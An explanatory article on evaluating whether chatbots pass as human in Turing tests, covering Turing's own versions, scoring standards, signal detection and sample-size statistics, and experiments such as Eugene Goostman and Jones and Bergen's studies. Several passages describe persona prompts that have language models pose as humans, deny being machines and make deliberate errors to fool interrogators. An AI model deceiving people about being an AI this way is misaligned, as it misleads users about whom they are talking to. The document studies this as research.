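# Evaluating whether a chatbot converses like a human: Turing tests, human judges and machine judges

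## Turing's imitation game and what "human-like" can mean

In a Turing test, a person exchanges typed messages with one or more hidden parties and then says whether each one is a human or a machine. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it as the "imitation game" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Philosophers have argued about it ever since, and from 1991 to 2019 programmers entered chatbots in a contest based on it, the Loebner Prize. More recently, researchers have run it as a controlled experiment on chatbots built from large language models. The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen found that some of these now pass, in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026).

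The interrogator is the person who asks the questions and gives the verdict. The hidden parties are the witnesses, a word Turing used. "Judge" covers the interrogator and any other person or program that gives a human-or-machine verdict without asking questions, for instance from a finished transcript.

People who work on these tests mean different things when they call a machine "human-like". These differences seem to cause some of the disagreement about what the tests show.

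### The game of 1950

Turing began by asking whether machines can think. He thought the ordinary meanings of "machine" and "think" were too vague to settle the question, so he replaced it with a game for three people.

A man (A) and a woman (B) play against an interrogator (C), who may be of either sex and sits in a separate room. C knows the other two only as X and Y, and at the end must say which is the man. They communicate by teleprinter, a pair of typewriters joined by a wire, so that C can't judge by tone of voice. The man tries to make C choose wrongly. If C asks about the length of X's hair and X is the man, he can reply that it is shingled, with strands of about nine inches. The woman tries to help C, and her best strategy is probably to tell the truth. She can also type that she is the woman and that C should ignore the other player, but this doesn't help, because the man can type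 the same.

A machine then takes the man's part. Turing asked whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman, so the test compares two error rates. If interrogators choose wrongly in 40 games out of 100 when a man plays the deceiver, a machine needs to cause only about 40 wrong choices in 100, not 50, to do as well as the man.

The philosopher Jack Copeland, who wrote the introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, argues that the man-woman game is part of the scoring. Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges dismissed it as a red herring. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025), in *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, followed Copeland and ran both the man-woman game and the game with a machine. Jones and Bergen left out the man-woman game and compared their interrogators' performance with chance.

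It is less clear whom the machine should imitate. Turing's text, read literally, has the machine play opposite a woman and try to pass for one, and some commentators think he meant that. But a few pages later he gives the part of B to a man. Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, counts four pairings of A and B in Turing's paper: man and woman, machine and woman, machine and man, and machine and machine. The last comes from Turing's remark that a large and fast enough computer could mimic any machine that moves between a finite number of definite states, so that an interrogator could not tell them apart. Copeland thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted a test of impersonating women, and points to Turing's radio talks, where the machine has to "pretend to be a man" or simply to imitate a brain. In current experiments, consistent with Copeland's reading, the machine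 poses as a person of no fixed sex.

Gonçalves draws a stronger conclusion from the shifting pairings and the missing details, such as how many interrogators a sound result would need. On this view, Turing offered a thought experiment, and people who stage "Turing tests" have taken him too literally. This reading goes somewhat too far, because Turing did write of waiting until the end of the century and then "doing the experiment described". He also gave figures for it, a 70 per cent chance of correct identification after five minutes of questioning. But he never wrote a protocol, so everyone who runs the test has had to make choices he left open.

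Turing wanted to separate a person's intellectual capacities from their physical ones, so witnesses may boast of their strength or charm, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration. Almost any intellectual subject is allowed. In his sample exchange, the witness declines to write a sonnet, then takes about thirty seconds to add 34957 and 70764 and answers 105621. The correct sum is 105721. The mistake is presumably deliberate, since Turing writes later in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would introduce errors to confuse the interrogator. Even in Turing's original version, then, a machine that plays well does arithmetic more slowly and less accurately than it could.

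### Chess in 1948, a jury in 1952

Turing had described a narrower version two years earlier, in a report called *Intelligent Machinery*. Two rather poor chess players, A and C, sit in separate rooms and pass moves between them. C plays against either A or a "paper machine", a third man who follows a written set of rules by hand as a computer would, and has to tell which. Turing expected C to find this quite difficult, and said he had done an experiment of roughly this kind. *Turing's 1948 'Paper Chess Machine' Test* (Łupkowski, 2019) treats it as the prototype of the later test and notes that C faces a single opponent at a time.

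Turing described another version of the test in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a BBC radio discussion with the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. A jury replaces the single interrogator and questions one contestant. Each jury judges "quite a number of times", and sometimes the contestant really is a man. Turing included real men because jurors could otherwise answer "machine" every time without thinking. The machine passes if it fools a considerable proportion of the jury, but Turing did not say how large.

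Turing did specify that the jurors should not be experts on machines. They may ask anything, and they need not stick to questions. A juror may, for example, accuse the contestant of only pretending to be a man. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot, in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*, adds that the machine may use all sorts of tricks to seem more like a man. Turing mentioned waiting a little before answering and making spelling mistakes.

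Scholars disagree about whether Turing's test needs two parties or three. Łupkowski holds that two are enough. The 1950 paper itself mentions a form of the game without player B, which Turing compared to a viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a student understands something or has only learnt it by heart. Temtsin and colleagues prefer the three-player game, arguing that it is the only one for which Turing gave a benchmark. Turing's texts support both views, and the choice matters more today for what each form can show than for what Turing intended.

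### Two parties or three

In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it is human. The usual measure is the pass rate, the share of conversations in which the interrogator judges the witness human. In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to one human and one machine at once and says which is the human. The measure is the win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine, which equals one minus the interrogators' accuracy. In Jones and Bergen's version, the two conversations appeared side by side on a split screen, and after five minutes the interrogator gave a verdict, a level of confidence and a reason.

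The three-party test is probably harder for the machine, and Jones and Bergen give two reasons. First, a two-party interrogator can compare the witness only with a mental picture of how people talk, while a three-party interrogator can compare it with an actual person on the other half of the screen. Second, a two-party interrogator doesn't know how many of the witnesses are machines, so a suspicious one can call every witness a machine. This isn't possible when each game has exactly one human. They conclude that a machine that does well in a two-party test is easily mistaken for a human, whereas one that wins 50% of the time in a three-party test is indistinguishable from a human. Temtsin and colleagues cite Proudfoot's related argument that people tend to see human traits in things that lack them, which helps a machine that an interrogator meets alone, and that a human competitor controls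 for this.

The machine's win rate also depends partly on whom the experimenters recruit as human witnesses. A witness who is bored, or who types one word at a time, makes the machine's task easier.

### Language models, prompts and ELIZA

The machine in a current test is nearly always a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. It writes by repeatedly choosing a likely continuation. Developers usually train it further on feedback so that it answers questions helpfully instead of just continuing them. The text a model receives before it replies is its prompt. A system prompt is a standing instruction from whoever runs the chatbot, and the person chatting normally does not see it.

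A persona prompt instructs the model to adopt a particular human character and way of writing. Jones and Bergen told their models to be a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they also ran the models with a prompt that told them to convince the interrogator they were human and supplied background facts but no character. Temtsin and colleagues told their model to be a student at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand who writes formally, in at most two sentences, makes frequent grammatical errors and denies being a robot. A test result therefore applies to a model and a prompt together, and a sentence such as "GPT-4 failed the Turing test" is incomplete because it omits the prompt.

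It is doubtful that Turing would have allowed persona prompts. Gonçalves quotes a 1951 lecture in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that it develops into a form its makers had planned. The machine was supposed to acquire human weaknesses by learning, without special coaching. Gonçalves argues that by this standard nobody has ever run a practical Turing test. Turing's radio remarks about tricks suggest that he might have allowed persona prompts, although he did not say there whether the machine should learn its tricks alone or its programmers could supply them.

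Many experimenters also include a deliberately weak machine, usually ELIZA, which the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. ELIZA searches each sentence for a keyword and applies that keyword's fixed rule to turn part of the sentence into a reply. A remark beginning "I am" may come back as "How long have you been" followed by the rest of the remark. If ELIZA finds no keyword, it replies with a stock phrase. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist, who would normally hand questions back. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA to check the interrogators. If people could not tell even ELIZA from a human, their failure to spot a better program would show only that they were careless or had too little time.

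### Five meanings of "human-like"

A Turing test can show that a machine is indistinguishable from a human, meaning that over many conversations judges do no better than chance at telling the two apart. This result describes the verdicts of one pool of judges on one machine under one set of conditions. It may disappear if the judges have more time or ask better questions, which is why Jones and Bergen repeated their experiment with fifteen minutes instead of five.

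Perceived human-likeness is how well a party's behaviour fits what judges expect of a human. A researcher can measure it with a rating scale and no human comparison. Because the standard is an expectation, a machine can meet it better than real people do. In the five-minute games, interrogators took one of Jones and Bergen's models for the human 73% of the time. They did no better than chance at identifying the real human, so by the usual definition the machine was indistinguishable from a person. But guessing would give a rate near 50%, so the interrogators did tell the two apart and mislabelled them, presumably because the machine came closer to their idea of a human than the human did.

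No judge's impression enters into statistical resemblance. Here the question is whether the machine's text has the same measurable make-up as human text: the same word frequencies, sentence lengths, rates of typing errors and so on. There is an exact link to indistinguishability, though only for an ideal judge. Suppose a judge sees one message, equally likely to come from a person or a machine, and knows how often each source produces every possible message. The judge's best achievable accuracy is then

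accuracy = ½ + ½ · D

where D, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the gaps between the two sets of frequencies. As an illustration, say that 30% of the machine's messages contain an exclamation mark and only 10% of the human ones do. If that is all the judge can go on, D is 0.2 and the best possible accuracy is 60%. Human judges do not know such frequencies, so they can sit at 50% while D is large, and a program that has counted them can still do much better.

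A chatbot can also match human text statistically and still be easy to tell from a person. Imagine a program that answers every message with a line drawn at random from real chat logs. Its individual lines would match human text perfectly, but its whole conversations would look nothing like a person's, and anyone would identify it as a program after two questions. A claim of statistical resemblance therefore needs to state the unit compared, such as single lines or whole conversations.

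Conversational quality usually means that the replies are relevant, coherent and informative, and that the speaker keeps track of what has already been said. People can rate it even when they know the speaker is a machine. In a Turing test, high quality can even make a witness seem less human, as Turing's wrong sum suggests. One of Jones and Bergen's interrogators judged a witness to be human because it had made an error, and reasons of this type, based on a witness's lack of knowledge, were among the more accurate ones.

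Anthropomorphism is treating something as human while knowing that it is a machine, for example by apologising to a chatbot for a late reply or worrying about hurting its feelings. An early example is the ELIZA effect, named after a very simple program to which people attributed human qualities. Proudfoot's argument for the three-party test uses the word more broadly, for a bias that can also affect the verdict of someone who does not know whether the witness is a human or a machine. The narrower sense is better here because it keeps the way people treat a known machine separate from the false belief that a machine is human.

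### Two cases

An ordinary helpful assistant answers a question about a tax form immediately, in tidy, polite paragraphs, and its users know from the first line that it is an AI. Suppose another program replies to a stranger's question with "look it up yourself, genius". The stranger concludes that it must be a person, because an AI would not be so rude.

| Sense of "human-like" | Assistant that users spot at once | Rude program that a judge takes for a person |
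|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishability | No | Unknown from one verdict |
| Perceived human-likeness | Low | High, for this judge |
| Statistical resemblance | Open | Open |
| Conversational quality | High | Low |
| Anthropomorphism | Possible | Not yet |

The assistant fails as an imitation but may still be the better conversation partner in every way its users care about. Their recognizing it as a machine does not settle whether its language statistically resembles a person's, because they may have noticed only its speed, and its wording might closely match that of a careful human adviser. They may also thank it and confide in it while knowing it is a machine. If users are asked to rate how "human-like" the assistant is without further explanation, some will rate its warmth and others whether it could pass for a person, so the average rating will mean very little.

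The rude program can fool a judge who is wrong about how often chatbots are rude. Suppose the judge believes that one stranger in 10 would be that curt, but only one chatbot in 200. The reply is then 20 times as likely from a person as from a chatbot, and a judge who began with even odds ends up about 95% sure of a human. But the one-in-200 estimate assumes that the chatbot is answering under its usual instructions, and it is wrong if a persona prompt calls for rudeness. A three-party test would not necessarily correct the error, because the interrogator talks to a real human but never to a machine they know to be one, and so can't check their belief about how machines talk.

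If a stranger mistakes a program that types insults for a person, that judgment is not evidence that the program converses well. An insult fits almost any question, so a program with a few dozen of them would not need to make sense of anything the stranger typed. The mistake is not anthropomorphism in the narrow sense either, because the stranger believes a person is at the other end. It would become anthropomorphism if the stranger learned the truth and still felt insulted.

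## What counts as passing: baselines, chance and sample size

Experimenters have used at least four standards for a pass, and the same result can meet one and miss another. Turing's own standard is the interrogators' error rate in the man-woman game. Most recent three-party experiments use chance, so a machine passes if it wins about half of its games. In a two-party test, an experimenter can compare the machine's pass rate with 50% or with the human baseline, which is how often the same pool of interrogators judges real people human. The most lenient standard, a 30% pass rate, comes from a prediction in Turing's 1950 paper.

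### The man-woman game and the coin toss

Temtsin and colleagues ran 37 man-woman games and 37 games with OpenAI's language model GPT-4-Turbo. Interrogators correctly identified the man in 16 of the man-woman games (43%) and the computer in 97% of the others. The model would have failed by any of the four standards.

The man-woman score is an awkward benchmark because, read literally, it requires a machine to cause 57% wrong choices, more than guessing would produce. Temtsin and colleagues found that 43% correct choices did not differ significantly from 50%, and suggested that chance could replace the man-woman game. That would save effort, because the man-woman game needs an extra person and lasted 24 minutes on average, against 14 for the game with the computer. But 37 games are too few to show that the two benchmarks are equivalent. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true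 rates that fit the result, runs from about 29% to 59%. If interrogators could really spot the man 59% of the time, a machine that they also spotted 59% of the time would pass by Turing's comparison but fail against a 50% benchmark.

A 50% pass mark is easier to justify in a three-party test than in a two-party one. If both witnesses in a three-party test were real people from the same pool, each would be picked as the human in half the games on average, whatever the interrogators were looking for. In a two-party test, interrogators can judge most witnesses human, or most of them machines, so the average pass rate for real people need not be 50%.

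### Eugene Goostman and the 30% threshold

On 6 and 7 June 2014, Kevin Warwick and Huma Shah ran a set of three-party tests at the Royal Society in London. Each of 30 judges played five five-minute games, one with each of five programs. One program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. In the University of Reading's *Turing Test success marks milestone in computing history* (2014), the organisers announced that it was the first program to pass the Turing test. Their rule was that a computer passes if people mistake it for a human more than 30% of the time, and they reported that Eugene had convinced 33% of the judges.

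The 30% figure comes from Turing's prediction that, by the end of the century, judges would have at most a 70% chance of correct identification. Copeland objected, in HuffPost UK's *Why Eugene Goostman Did Not Pass the Turing Test*, that the organisers had confused a prediction about the year 2000 with a statement of what counts as passing. Turing did not expect a machine to pass until at least 2050, so he cannot have thought the two were the same. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber, in *No the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), holds that a pass means judges do no better than chance, and that Turing was predicting success on a much easier test, at which ELIZA had arguably succeeded decades before 2000. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Turing Test Is Not A Gallup Poll*, calls the figure a throwaway remark, and Aaronson, in *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman”*, also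 says that Turing never made a number the condition for passing.

Warwick and Shah (2015) concede in *Passing the Turing Test Does Not Mean the End of Humanity* that Turing's sentence about the 70% reads like a prediction, but point out that it is the only place where he attached figures to his game. That is a weak reason for treating it as a rule. Turing had already given a standard without a figure, the comparison with the man-woman game, and he introduced the 70% as one of his "own beliefs". A few sentences later he defended publishing conjectures as long as readers can tell them from proved facts.

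The score is also open to question. Judges could mark each witness as human, machine or unsure, and Warwick and Shah (2015), in *Can machines think?*, counted every mark except "machine" as a success for the program. Of the ten judges who make up the 33%, six marked Eugene as human and four were unsure. So only 20% of all the judges mistook the program for a human, which is below the press release's threshold. Warwick and Shah still consider their count strict because it leaves out three judges who recognised Eugene as a machine but failed to recognise the person beside it as human. Including them would raise the figure to 43%.

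A forced choice between the two witnesses would have given Eugene a lower score. In the marks that Warwick and Shah report, three judges rated Eugene as more human than the person, seven rated the two the same, and 20 rated the person as more human. If the ties are split evenly, Eugene wins about 22% of the time and the judges are right about 78% of the time. By that measure, even Turing's prediction had not quite come true, although Copeland accepted in HuffPost UK that it had.

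Thirty judges are also too few to show whether a program like Eugene has a true success rate above 30%. The 95% confidence interval for ten successes out of 30 is about 19% to 51%, and with one success fewer Eugene would have scored exactly 30% and failed. A program with a true rate of 25% would get ten or more successes in about one in five such events. The contest also had five programs, which made it more likely that at least one would pass by chance. The other four scored between 7% and 27%.

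If "unsure" counts as a success, a machine could pass by saying nothing, as Warwick and Shah themselves point out. In one conversation during the 2014 tests, Cleverbot sent only blank replies, apparently because of a technical fault, and the judge marked it as unsure. This problem comes from their scoring, though they treat it as a quirk of Turing's test. Turing's interrogator has to say which player is which, so a silent player next to a talkative one would presumably lose nearly every time.

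The judges had little to go on even when the programs worked, because the five minutes covered both conversations and replies were often slow. One judge, the computer scientist Luke Hunsberger, told Shieber he had roughly four or five exchanges with each witness.

### Sensitivity and response bias

In a two-party test, a 50% standard can also mislead, though it seems safer than 30%. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, reported that interrogators judged GPT-4 human in 54% of conversations, ELIZA in 22% and real people in 67%. Jones and Bergen declared that GPT-4 had passed, because 54% did not differ significantly from 50% while ELIZA's rate was clearly lower. But the interrogators judged real people human significantly more often than GPT-4, so they could tell the difference to some extent. They also leaned towards answering "human".

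Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, separates those two things. Suppose each conversation leaves the interrogator with an impression of how human the witness seemed, and treat that impression as a score. Scores for real people vary, and so do scores for the machine, but the human scores are higher on average. The interrogator answers "human" whenever the score is above some cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Response bias depends on where the interrogator puts the cut-off. If both sets of scores follow the normal bell curve with the same spread, then

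d′ = z(human pass rate) − z(machine pass rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. For the 2024 figures, z(67%) is 0.44 and z(54%) is 0.10, which gives a d′ of about 0.34. The usual measure of bias is minus the average of the two z values, here −0.27, and the minus sign means a lean towards "human".

In a three-party test the interrogator has two impressions and picks the witness with the higher score. The gap between the two scores averages d′, and its standard deviation is √2, because the two variances of 1 add up. The interrogator is right whenever the gap is positive, so

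accuracy = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ reverses z and turns a position on the curve back into a proportion. With d′ at 0.34 the accuracy comes to about 59%. A machine that interrogators judged human more than half the time would therefore be expected to lose a three-party test by about 59 games to 41.

In the next table, the sensitivity stays at 0.34 and only the cut-off changes. The middle row has the 2024 figures, and the other two are invented.

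| Interrogators | Human pass rate | Machine pass rate | Predicted three-party accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 40% | 28% | 59% |
| As in the 2024 study | 67% | 54% | 59% |
| Trusting | 85% | 76% | 59% |

The same machine falls short of even the 30% threshold with suspicious interrogators and easily passes 50% with trusting ones, although all three groups of interrogators are equally good at telling it from a person. A machine's pass rate is therefore close to meaningless without a human baseline from the same interrogators. Interrogators are also poor at guessing how many machines they will meet. In the 2024 study, only about a quarter of the witnesses were human, yet interrogators judged nearly half of all witnesses human.

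The estimate of 0.34 is imprecise. With roughly 100 conversations per type of witness, a simple approximation puts the 95% interval for d′ between about 0 and 0.7, which corresponds to 50% to 69% accuracy. The statistical model that Jones and Bergen fitted separated people from GPT-4 somewhat more clearly (p = 0.017). Their earlier public experiment, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023), gives a more precise estimate. Its most successful GPT-4 prompt had a pass rate of 49.7% over 855 games, against 66% for people over 793. Although GPT-4's pass rate was almost exactly at chance, the d′ is 0.42, which predicts about 62% accuracy in a three-party test, with an interval from 58% to 65%.

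A real test may break the assumptions behind these predictions. A three-party interrogator has to divide five minutes between two witnesses, which should lower accuracy, but can compare them side by side, which might raise it by more than the formula predicts. Pooling interrogators with different cut-offs also makes d′ look smaller than it is for a typical interrogator. The results for ELIZA allow a rough check. Interrogators judged ELIZA to be human 22% of the time, against 67% for real humans, which gives a d′ of 1.21 and a predicted accuracy of 80%. In the three-party games that Jones and Bergen ran later, with other participants, interrogators correctly picked the human over ELIZA 77% of the time in five-minute games and 83% in fifteen-minute games.

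### A pass as a null result

Experimenters normally try to show a difference, but a machine passes a Turing test scored against chance when the experimenter finds no significant difference from a 50% win rate. This null result is easy to get by running too few games. A machine that wins only two games out of ten is not significantly below 50% at the usual 5% level, because a machine that interrogators could not tell from a person would win two or fewer about 5.5% of the time.

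Jones and Bergen acknowledge the problem, and one of their passes illustrates it. With the persona prompt, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B won 49 of 108 games with undergraduates as interrogators. That is 45%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 55%. The result counted as a pass because the interval includes 50%. But the interval also includes 40%, a win rate at which interrogators would pick out the real person three times in five.

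The chance that an experiment will detect a difference of a given size, if the difference is real, is its power. With 108 games, the power to detect interrogators who are right 60% of the time is only about 55%. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and the number of games needed for that is

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the conventional 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the target of 80% power. The 0.5 is the standard deviation of a single game's result when interrogators guess, and the square root is the standard deviation when they are right 60% of the time. The 0.1 is the gap between 50% and 60%.

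More games make it less likely that a detectable machine slips through, but a null result still isn't positive evidence that machine and human are alike. An equivalence test can supply that evidence. The experimenter decides in advance how far from 50% is close enough, say 10 points either way, and then has to show that the true win rate is above 40% and below 60%. In practice this means that the whole 90% interval must fall between those limits. If the true rate is exactly 50%, the number of games needed for 80% power is

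n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × 0.25 / 0.1² ≈ 214

and the machine passes if it wins between 98 and 116 of the 214. LLaMa's 49 wins in 108 do not meet this standard, because the 90% interval starts at about 38%. The advantage of the method is that a small experiment now makes it harder for a machine to pass.

The margin is a matter of judgment, and experimenters may disagree about it. The 59% accuracy predicted for GPT-4 is just within 10 points of 50%, so with enough games GPT-4 would count as equivalent to a person. An experimenter who thinks 59% is too high could use a margin of 5 points, which would require about 856 games.

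An equivalence test also fails a machine that wins too often. To find out only whether the machine does worse than people, an experimenter can drop the upper limit and test whether the win rate is above 40%, which takes about 155 games. By that standard, all the persona-prompted results in Jones and Bergen's 2026 paper are passes except LLaMa's with the undergraduates. Jones and Bergen also tested whether each model won significantly more than half its games, a standard they had not seen anyone apply before. GPT-4.5 met it with both undergraduates and paid online participants. It is unclear why a machine would beat real people at seeming human, but a win rate significantly above 50% is at least a positive finding, and a small sample cannot produce it by default.

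### Control witnesses and repeated games

Interrogators who click at random will also produce a 50% win rate, and experimenters include ELIZA to catch this. But ELIZA is much easier to spot than a good language model, so it only catches gross failures. The undergraduates picked ELIZA as the human in 18% of games, and an experiment needs fewer than 20 games to detect a difference from 50% that large. It needs ten times as many to detect that interrogators are right 60% of the time. An experiment can therefore pass its ELIZA check and still be unable to detect a difference like the one between GPT-4 and people. A program that interrogators identify correctly only about 60% of the time would be a more informative control, though nobody can be sure in advance which program that would be. The interrogators' confidence is some further evidence against guessing. Jones and Bergen report that those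 who judged GPT-4 human in the 2024 study were 73% confident on average, but confident people can also do no better than chance.

The calculations so far treat every game as independent, which isn't quite right when the same person plays several, because some people are better judges than others. Four games from one person provide less evidence than one game from each of four people. A standard correction divides the number of games by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of games per player and ρ is the correlation between results from the same player. With a correlation of 0.2, 200 games from 50 players provide as much evidence as 125 independent games.

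In the five-minute games of the 2026 study, each undergraduate or online participant was the interrogator in four games but met each persona-prompted model only once, so LLaMa's 108 games came from 108 different interrogators. Each participant was also the human witness in four games, so an unconvincing witness could have lost several games to the machines. The 2024 study avoided this problem because each participant played only one round.

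Repetition also changes how people play. In Jones and Bergen's public online experiment, accuracy rose with the number of games a person had played. One of their GPT-4 prompts had a pass rate of 43% in 87 first games but 31% over all 446 games. Sometimes too few people were online, so players met one machine after another, and their feedback suggested that they began to expect a machine every time. Jones and Bergen discarded 2,104 of 6,845 games because the interrogator had faced an AI in each of the previous three. In signal detection terms, those players had moved their cut-off, and a lower pass rate for the machine would not have meant they had become better at recognising it.

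### The identification ratio

Sociologists who run imitation games between social groups use another score, and it has begun to appear in tests of language models. The identification ratio is

(correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to 1, when every verdict is right, and guessing gives about 0. If nobody is undecided, it equals twice the accuracy minus one, so 60% accuracy corresponds to 0.2 and Turing's 70% to 0.4.

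Segersven and Henttonen's *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. Each judge gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 4, and the researchers counted verdicts rated 1 as undecided. The final count was 17 correct, 16 incorrect and 3 undecided, so the ratio of correct minus incorrect verdicts to all verdicts was 1/36, or 0.03. Judges also gave a verdict after each question, 178 in all. For these, the researchers calculated a ratio for each judge and averaged the ratios, so that a judge who asked 13 questions counted no more than one who asked three.

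Under the criterion set in advance, the model would pass if the ratio did not differ significantly from zero, so this pass is a null result from 36 games. The 95% interval around 0.03 runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, and 0.36 corresponds to 68% accuracy. If judges could pick out the human 60% of the time, an experiment of this size would have had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting that ability.

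The ratio treats an undecided judge more sensibly than the 2014 scoring did, because an unsure verdict counts for neither side. Eugene Goostman's 20 correct verdicts, six incorrect and four unsure give a ratio of 0.47, which is a good result for the judges. But very different sets of verdicts can give the same ratio. A pool of judges with 30 correct verdicts, none incorrect and 70 undecided has a ratio of 0.3, and so does a pool with 65 correct and 35 incorrect. The first pool is never wrong when it reaches a decision, while the second is wrong about a third of the time. The ratio alone hides this difference, so experimenters should report the three counts with it.

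## Live text tests with human interrogators

Before language models, most live Turing tests were contests. Temtsin and colleagues recount that when the Loebner Prize began in 1991, jurors could question each contestant on only one topic, chosen by the contestant. The organisers adopted the three-party format in 2004 and never awarded the $100,000 grand prize. The first large tests of language models, in 2023, had one witness per conversation, which is easier to organise because a game against a machine needs only one person online.

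### One witness at a time

In 2023 the Israeli company AI21 Labs launched the online game "Human or Not?". Players chatted for two minutes with a partner, who was either another player or a bot, and then guessed which. In *Human or Not?*, Jannai, Meron and colleagues (2023) report more than 1.5 million players and 10 million guesses in the first month. Players took turns and had 20 seconds and 100 characters for each message, so a chat usually contained four or five messages from each side.

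The bots ran on several language models, including GPT-4 and AI21's Jurassic-2, and each had a persona prompt. One was Maria, a 42-year-old production worker from Rio de Janeiro who is witty, spells badly and refuses to answer factual questions. Another was Moses, who invited the player to join him on his journey to the promised land. The software gave some bots local news and weather, delayed their replies to imitate typing, and let some end the chat if the player was offensive.

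Players guessed correctly in 68% of games overall, 60% of games against bots and 73% of games against people. Jannai and colleagues note that the overall figure is close to Turing's 70%. The comparison is loose, because the overall figure depends on how often players met a bot. Given these percentages, bots must have been the partner in fewer than half of the games, probably around 38%. A player who always answered "human" would then have been right about 62% of the time.

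Sensitivity is more informative. Players judged people human 73% of the time and judged bots human 40% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 0.87 and a predicted three-party accuracy of 73%. Interrogators in Jones and Bergen's 2023 experiment achieved a d′ of only 0.42 against the best GPT-4 prompt, even though they had up to five minutes. One likely reason for the difference is that AI21 wanted an entertaining game, so some bots made implausible claims, such as being Moses. The players' own behaviour probably made the bots look better than they were. Every player was both interrogator and witness, and many pretended to be bots for fun, with "As an AI language model" becoming one of the most common phrases in messages written by people.

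In Jones and Bergen's 2023 experiment, run on a public website, only the interrogator gave a verdict, and the human witness only had to seem human. They recruited 1,979 people through social media and tried 45 combinations of model, prompt and temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. GPT-4's pass rate ranged from 6% to 50% depending on the combination. The older GPT-3.5 never got above 20%, which was worse than ELIZA's 22%. With one of AI21's published prompts, GPT-4 passed in 21% of 43 games, about half the rate that AI21's bots had achieved in two-minute chats.

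The best prompt described a young, slightly rude person who types in lower case, spells badly, is bad at maths and isn't really trying to convince anyone. It was a lightly edited version of a prompt that had passed in 39% of games, and the main change was an instruction to be less informal. Similar edits to other prompts did not help. Telling a model to make more spelling and grammar mistakes raised the pass rate in all three of Jones and Bergen's comparisons, though some of the groups were small.

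These comparisons between prompts are uneven because some prompts faced a larger share of first-time interrogators than others. Of the best prompt's 855 games, 709 were the interrogator's first, a much larger share than for the GPT-4 prompt that had a pass rate of 43% in first games and 31% overall. The best prompt led that GPT-4 prompt by 19 percentage points over all games but by only 8 in first games, so more than half of the gap may have come from the difference in interrogators' experience.

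The controlled follow-up removed that problem. Jones and Bergen recruited 500 paid participants through the website Prolific, and each played one game. Some acted as the human witnesses, and the others questioned a person, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or ELIZA for five minutes. People passed in 67% of their games and GPT-4 in 54%. GPT-3.5 passed in 50%, not significantly less than GPT-4, which Jones and Bergen had not predicted.

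In the public experiment, GPT-3.5 had passed in only 14% of 28 games with nearly the same prompt. The Prolific interrogators don't seem to have been more lenient in general, since the rates for people and ELIZA hardly changed between the two experiments. More likely causes of the difference are a newer version of GPT-3.5 and the revised prompt, which included more recent news. A later version of the study added GPT-4o, which interrogators judged human 77% of the time when it had a persona prompt.

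### Two laptops in Christchurch

Temtsin and colleagues thought that these experiments had departed too far from Turing's instructions, mainly by using one witness and a five-minute limit. They invited people from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand to play in person. The human contestant sat in one room and the interrogator in another with two laptops, one for each conversation. Before the game, everyone practised on a dummy chatbot that repeated a few stock lines, and answered a question to check that they understood their role. The interrogator then talked for as long as they liked and stuck a note reading "human" or "computer" on each laptop. The decision became final when the interrogator left the room and the door closed.

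Because Turing said the interrogators should not be experts on machines, the team kept computer science and philosophy students out of the games with the computer. It also dropped eight trials because someone had misunderstood their role. The interrogator correctly identified the machine in 36 of the remaining 37 games with GPT-4-Turbo (97%). The 95% confidence interval starts at about 86%, so the small sample does not put the result in doubt.

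Temtsin and colleagues chose GPT-4-Turbo because it cost less to run than GPT-4. Their prompt asked for a formal but ungrammatical style, which is odd for a student. They also instructed the model to answer questions strictly, seldom ask any, and wait before answering to simulate thinking and typing. A language model cannot delay its replies, because other software controls when its text is sent, and Temtsin and colleagues describe no separate delay. If the replies did arrive at once, their speed alone could have revealed that they came from a machine.

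### The split-screen experiments

Jones and Bergen ran the three-party experiments in their 2026 paper online with two groups. The first was 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, with a mean age of 21, who took part for course credit. The second was 158 people from Prolific, with a mean age of 39. An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), gives the full prompts and reports that the Prolific participants were paid $13.75 for about 50 minutes. Nobody earned more for guessing correctly or for convincing an interrogator.

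Each person played up to eight rounds and never met the same person twice. As interrogators they faced one machine from each of four groups:

- GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt
- LLaMa-3.1-405B with the persona prompt
- one of those two models without the persona
- a weaker control, either ELIZA or GPT-4o without the persona

The interrogators received no feedback between rounds, so they could not learn from their mistakes. Because each interrogator was due to talk to both persona-prompted models, the second might have sounded suspiciously like the first. Jones and Bergen checked whether interrogators did better the second time and found that they did not.

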